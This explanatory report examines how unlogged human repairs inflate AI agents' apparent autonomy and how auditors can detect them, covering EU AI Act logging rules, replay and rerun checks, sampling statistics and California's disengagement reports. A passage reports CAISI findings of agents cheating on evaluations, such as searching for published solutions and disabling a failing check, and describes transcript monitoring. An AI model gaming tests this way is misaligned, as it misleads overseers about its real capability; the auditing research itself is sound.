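Chaining protects only what someone wrote down. If the supervisor fixes the settings and never makes entry 2, the log goes straight from the upload to the successful test booking, and all its fingerprints are still valid. An entry that was false when written also gets a valid fingerprint. A company could therefore advertise a tamper-proof log of its agents' work and still hide every rescue edit.

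### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight, but these apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, education or access to essential services. A coding agent that builds a dentist's booking page would probably not qualify. The act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Four articles matter most here:

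- *Article 12* requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and to monitor how the system works.
- The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene or stop it.
- *Article 19* requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, normally for at least six months.
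- The European Commission's text of *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty to keep logs. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these articles expressly requires anyone to record a rescue edit. Article 14 lets people override the system but doesn't require a record when they do. Article 12 comes closest. It requires the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database, to identify the people who verified a match.

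Suppose an agent shortlists job applicants and a recruiter restores several whom it wrongly rejected. Repeated wrongful rejections are relevant to the system's risks, so there is a good argument that Article 12 covers corrections made inside the system. But if the recruiter exports the list and corrects it in a spreadsheet, the system has no event to record. The employer may still have to act, even though the shortlist has been corrected. Article 26 requires a deployer to inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk, as the act defines it.

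*Article 12* of the EU AI Act deals with what a system can log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual contents, such as inputs, outputs and errors, are not enough when people and AI work together, and proposes adding changes of authority, oversight checkpoints, "repair episodes" and who owned the final decision. This is a proposed interpretation of the law, illustrated with an invented hiring case and a real dispute over Air Canada's chatbot. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives companies similar practical advice. It counts a named reviewer, a defined trigger for intervening and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong as evidence of oversight, but not an organisation chart.

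The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products already covered by EU safety law.

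### What recording costs

At the earlier example's rate of about 0.7 repairs per run, a team with 100 runs a week would have about 70 repairs to record. Recording them takes 35 minutes at 30 seconds each, but at two minutes each it takes well over two hours, and some supervisors will stop doing it. A sensible compromise is to require a full entry only when the edit could have changed whether the run counted as a success. Other edits, such as a corrected comma, would need only a single mark or no record.

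A month of entries with names and times would also show how quickly Supervisor B works, how often B steps in and perhaps when B takes breaks. Like the planted-error tests described earlier, such a record could give B a reason to hide repairs. The team can reduce this problem by replacing the name with a code and giving the key to someone outside B's line of management, since most analysts need to know that a human made the edit but not which one. Article 26 also makes its six-month minimum retention period subject to data protection law, so keeping every record indefinitely isn't a safe policy.

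Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of the record private. Transcripts can contain clients' data, passwords and prompts that took months to develop. The sample entry withholds the database address for this reason. Replacing a password with its fingerprint may not be safe, because an attacker can compute the fingerprints of likely passwords until one matches.

Publishing the number of runs that a human repaired would reveal very little about how an agent works, so a claim of trade secrecy like the one prosecutors attribute to nate's founder is harder to justify. A company could publish its count of interventions and the latest fingerprint of its log, and let an auditor read the log under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could check that the count matches the log and that nobody has changed the log since the company published the fingerprint.

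## How to find edits that the record leaves out

A chained log can't reveal a repair that nobody logged. Suppose Supervisor B entered the database address in run 18 at 14:09 without logging the edit. An auditor (anyone who later checks the record) can look for the missing step by comparing copies of the work, replaying the log, rerunning the task or asking the supervisor.

### Comparing the agent's last output with the delivered work

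The auditor needs a copy of the work as it stood when the agent last acted and a copy of what was delivered. Software lists the differences, and the auditor tries to match each one to a logged edit or an automatic change by the server. Any unmatched difference may be a hidden edit. If Supervisor B had corrected the deposit formula after the agent finished, the auditor would see one changed line with no matching log entry.

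The check takes little effort, but it covers only what both copies contain. Comparing only the app's files would find nothing in run 18, because the database address is in the server's settings. The copies therefore have to include the settings, the database and anything else the page depends on. Servers also update files automatically, and an auditor who has to explain 200 harmless differences per run will probably start skimming them.

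Comparing the two copies also misses an edit made before the agent's last step. If the supervisor corrects the formula while the agent is still working and the agent then saves the whole folder, both copies contain the correction. Software could catch such an edit by saving the state after every step and checking that the next step starts from the same state.

### Replaying the logged steps

In a replay, the auditor restores the original state and executes the agent's logged commands in order, without calling the model again. If the commands don't produce the delivered website, the log is probably missing something. A replay of run 18 would end with a blank database address and an error on the booking page, no matter which window the supervisor had used. It would also expose the mid-run correction, because the logged commands would write the old formula.

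Replaying the agent's run requires the exact text of every command, the starting files and the same versions of all the software. Outside services must also respond as they did the first time, and often they won't. The auditor can feed in recorded responses instead, which also prevents the replay from sending real emails or charging a real card again.

A failed replay is a reason to investigate rather than proof of an edit. A successful replay shows that the logged steps were enough to produce the result, but not who thought of them. If a supervisor had dictated the commands to the agent in an unlogged message, the replay would still succeed.

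### Rerunning the task with no human access

The auditor can also give the agent the same task from the same saved state, lock everyone else out and see whether the agent succeeds. This measures the unaided success rate directly and can expose help that the first two checks miss, such as an unlogged hint.

The saved state must be older than the repair. If the copy already holds the database address, or the agent saved it in notes it keeps between runs, the rerun will succeed because of the earlier repair. The auditor also needs the same version of the model, which its developer may have withdrawn.

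An auditor learns little about a run from rerunning it once, because an agent that succeeds 70% of the time will fail three reruns in ten even if nobody has hidden anything. Rerunning a group of tasks works better. Suppose the weekly reports show a 70% success rate and the auditor reruns a random selection of the tasks. If the agent's true unaided rate were 70%, it would still succeed in two or fewer of five reruns 16% of the time, but in eight or fewer of 20 only 0.5% of the time. The auditor should select from all the runs, not only the reported successes, because those probably include more than their share of easy tasks.

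### Asking the supervisors and checking their hours

Large amounts of hidden labour show up in payrolls. Comparing the hours of Presto's order-entry workers with its claimed automation rate would have shown that the two didn't match. Two-minute repairs are much harder to find this way, because even thirty of them take only an hour of a 40-hour week. A server's login records are more useful, because they can show that Supervisor B signed in at 14:09 when the log has no entry for that time.

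An interview can fill such a gap if it takes place soon after a particular run and is about that run. For example, "Who entered the database address in run 18?" has a definite answer. General questions about how independently an agent works tend to produce answers that nobody can interpret.

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) covers eleven teams at a software company where Verì works. Verì interviewed colleagues in calls of 10 to 30 minutes, taking notes but not recording them, and analyzed 98 interview records. On one team's form, 32 of 33 people reported that their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. Their answers don't show how many of them let agents work alone, because the question didn't distinguish what a tool could do from what people used it for, or ask how closely they supervised it.

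Another form did ask about human control. Of ten people, one described an agent working unsupervised, three said the agent needed approval, two answered no and four were unsure. Verì reports the two results separately and doesn't calculate an overall rate of agent use. The interview notes also mention a recurring automated workflow, but don't consistently record what the AI did, where someone approved the work or when people intervened.

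The study wasn't about hidden edits, and answers from ten people at one company can't establish a rate for anyone else. Nobody checked those answers against what people did. Still, even if everyone answered honestly, an auditor would need more than their answers to determine how autonomous a workflow is.

The four checks have different blind spots:

| Hidden help | Compare copies | Replay | Rerun | Ask and check hours |
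|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address entered in the settings panel after the upload | Yes, if the copies include the settings | Yes | Only over many runs | Yes, if the supervisor remembers or the server logs the login |
| Formula corrected in the agent's folder mid-run | Only if software compares every step | Yes | Only over many runs | If the supervisor remembers |
| Fix dictated in an unlogged message | No | No | Only over many runs | If the supervisor remembers |
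| Failed attempts deleted from the record | No | No | Only over many runs | Perhaps, if the bill for the model is too high for the logged runs |

### How many runs to audit

Suppose a share x of runs hide an edit, the check catches a hidden edit with probability d, and the auditor picks n runs at random. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − xd)^n

If 10% of runs contain a hidden edit and the check always detects it (d = 1), an audit of 30 runs has a 96% chance of finding at least one.

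An audit can find no hidden edits even when some exist. If a perfect check finds none in 60 runs, the true rate of runs with hidden edits could still be as high as about 5%. At any higher rate, the audit would have found one at least 95% of the time. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of runs checked.

An imperfect check makes both results worse:

| Chance that the check catches an edit | Chance of finding one in 30 runs, if 10% hide an edit | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Highest plausible rate after 60 clean runs |
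|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 29 | 5% |
| 50% | 79% | 59 | 10% |
| 20% | 45% | 149 | 24% |

These limits also affect the success rate. Suppose supervisors report that 70% of runs succeeded unaided, and the auditor checks 60 of those successes and finds no edits. If the check catches every edit, at most about 5% of the successes involved a hidden edit, so the true unaided rate is probably at least 66%. If the check catches only one edit in five, the true rate could be as low as 53%.

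The auditor therefore needs to know d, and the only good way to measure it is to test the check. A colleague could secretly repair 20 practice runs, some by editing files and some by changing settings, and see how many the auditor finds.

The formula also assumes that the auditor picks runs independently. Suppose one of ten supervisors repairs every run they oversee and the other nine repair none, so that again 10% of runs hide an edit. An auditor who draws 30 runs from the whole team has a 96% chance of finding a hidden edit. One who picks three supervisors and checks ten runs from each has only a 30% chance, because the three must include the supervisor who makes the repairs.

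### What reviews of transcripts have found

When there are too many transcripts to read, researchers increasingly use AI models to search them. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators first choose a question and then confirm that the logs contain everything needed to answer it.

Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and another model plays the customer. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy. Across 13 models, the share of tasks that an agent could be expected to solve five times out of five averaged 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, so the published scores made the agents look worse than they were. But the instructions for the AI reviewers covered only failed runs, so this method would tend to miss flaws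 that let an agent pass when it should have failed.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for scores inflated by cheating, which Hamin and Edelman define in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test works. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, models looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and gamed the tests in 0.2%. On CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, in which agents must exploit a known software vulnerability, they succeeded by cheating in 4.8% of logs.

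CAISI gives examples of OpenAI models cheating. GPT-5 searched the web for published solutions to hacking challenges. o4-mini was told to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it disabled the check. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a particular vulnerability but overwhelmed it with random data instead. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

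According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three AI models read each transcript alongside a list of known tricks, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in 0.3% of transcripts, an auditor who reads 30 at random has a 9% chance of seeing even one case and would have to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance.

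Agents did all of this cheating. The reviewers read instructions, messages, tool calls and the responses to those calls. UK AISI lists the same contents as typical in its review of almost 6,400 transcripts. CyberScoop reports that UK AISI can currently detect cheating through manual review and AI monitoring, but that future models may hide their actions better. An address that a supervisor types into another browser tab is already missing from such transcripts.

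To find human edits, reviewers would need the transcript, the server's login records, changes to its settings and the saved state between steps. Their instructions would also have to change, so that they trace each part of the result to a logged step and flag any part that no step explains. Some edits leave traces in ordinary transcripts. For example, a reviewer could notice if an agent writes one deposit formula and four steps later reads a different one in the same file. There seems to be no published measurement of how often AI reviewers catch hidden human edits.

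AI reviewers also raise false alarms, so people would still have a lot of checking to do. Kirgis and colleagues report that when GPT-5 reviewed τ-Bench, it caught 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. About two thirds of its flags were correct, largely because half of the tasks were flawed. Some critics object that AI reviewers are as unreliable as the agents they review. Kirgis and colleagues reply, plausibly, that spotting one behaviour in a transcript is far easier than doing the whole task.

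Suppose a reviewer with the same error rates examined 100 runs, ten of which hid an edit. It would flag about nine of those ten and 43 of the other 90, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. The total number of flags would be a poor indication of whether any runs hid edits, since the reviewer would raise about 52 with ten hidden edits and 48 with none. A person would have to check each flagged run, but that is only about half of the 100.

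### When honesty costs the supervisor

Audits also affect whether supervisors hide their repairs. Suppose a company deducts one point from a supervisor's performance review for each logged repair, audits 10% of runs, and catches half of the hidden edits in those runs. A hidden edit then has a 5% chance of being caught, so a supervisor who cares only about points will hide repairs unless the penalty for being caught exceeds 20 points. If supervisors lose no points for logging a repair, even a small penalty is enough to deter them from hiding it.

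The calculation applies only to deliberate concealment, since a penalty won't do much to stop people from forgetting. But deducting points for interventions can also discourage supervisors from intervening, so that a broken booking page goes live because nobody wanted to lose a point by fixing it. It would be better to judge supervisors by how well their logs match the audits than by how often they intervened.

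### California's disengagement reports

Makers of self-driving cars have had to report human interventions for longer than makers of software agents. From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing such cars on public roads to file an annual report of every "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required a human to take over. It also required companies to describe each event in plain language and state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started it.

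That record is better than most software teams keep, but it had large gaps. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) notes that the reports left out simulations, testing on private roads or in other states, and any service run under a deployment permit. Companies needed that permit to charge passengers, so the reports didn't cover Waymo's paid rides, although Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025. The DMV also cautions that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

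The definition also left out most remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere guides a car when it is stuck or its software is uncertain how to proceed. The autonomous mode stays on, so there is no disengagement to report. This help usually corresponds to a hint or an approval in an agent's work, but it can amount to a takeover. Tesla's assistants, for example, may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

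Nobody outside the self-driving car companies knows how often remote assistants help their cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says he asked seven companies in February 2026 and all seven refused to answer. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although the companies maintain that their cars do the driving and would ignore dangerous advice. A count of remote interventions would therefore include some that made the driving worse.

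On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted new rules that abolish disengagement reports. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some of the rules took effect at once and others will follow in stages. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that the reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights" and that commenters wanted to avoid overreporting routine events. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones, which is broader than the rule's own definition. Two companies that read the rule differently could have reported very different numbers for the same driving, but none of these documents shows that a company hid disengagements.

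Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a system failure prevents the car from driving reliably. They must also report miles driven, certain cases of hard braking during testing, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it. Companies with deployment permits must report all of these except the hard braking. Previously, the DMV learned of immobilizations only from social media and the news.

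Dropping precautionary takeovers may remove a lot of noise for a safety regulator. But it also removes useful evidence for anyone estimating how often the cars would manage alone, because a driver who steps in early may have prevented a failure.

California now requires remote assistants for autonomous vehicles to have training and a driving licence, and companies must identify these assistants to the DMV. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes no duty to report how often they help. An immobilization report must list what people tried before someone retrieved or drove the car, so it may include remote advice that failed. If the advice works and the car drives on, the company has no immobilization to report.
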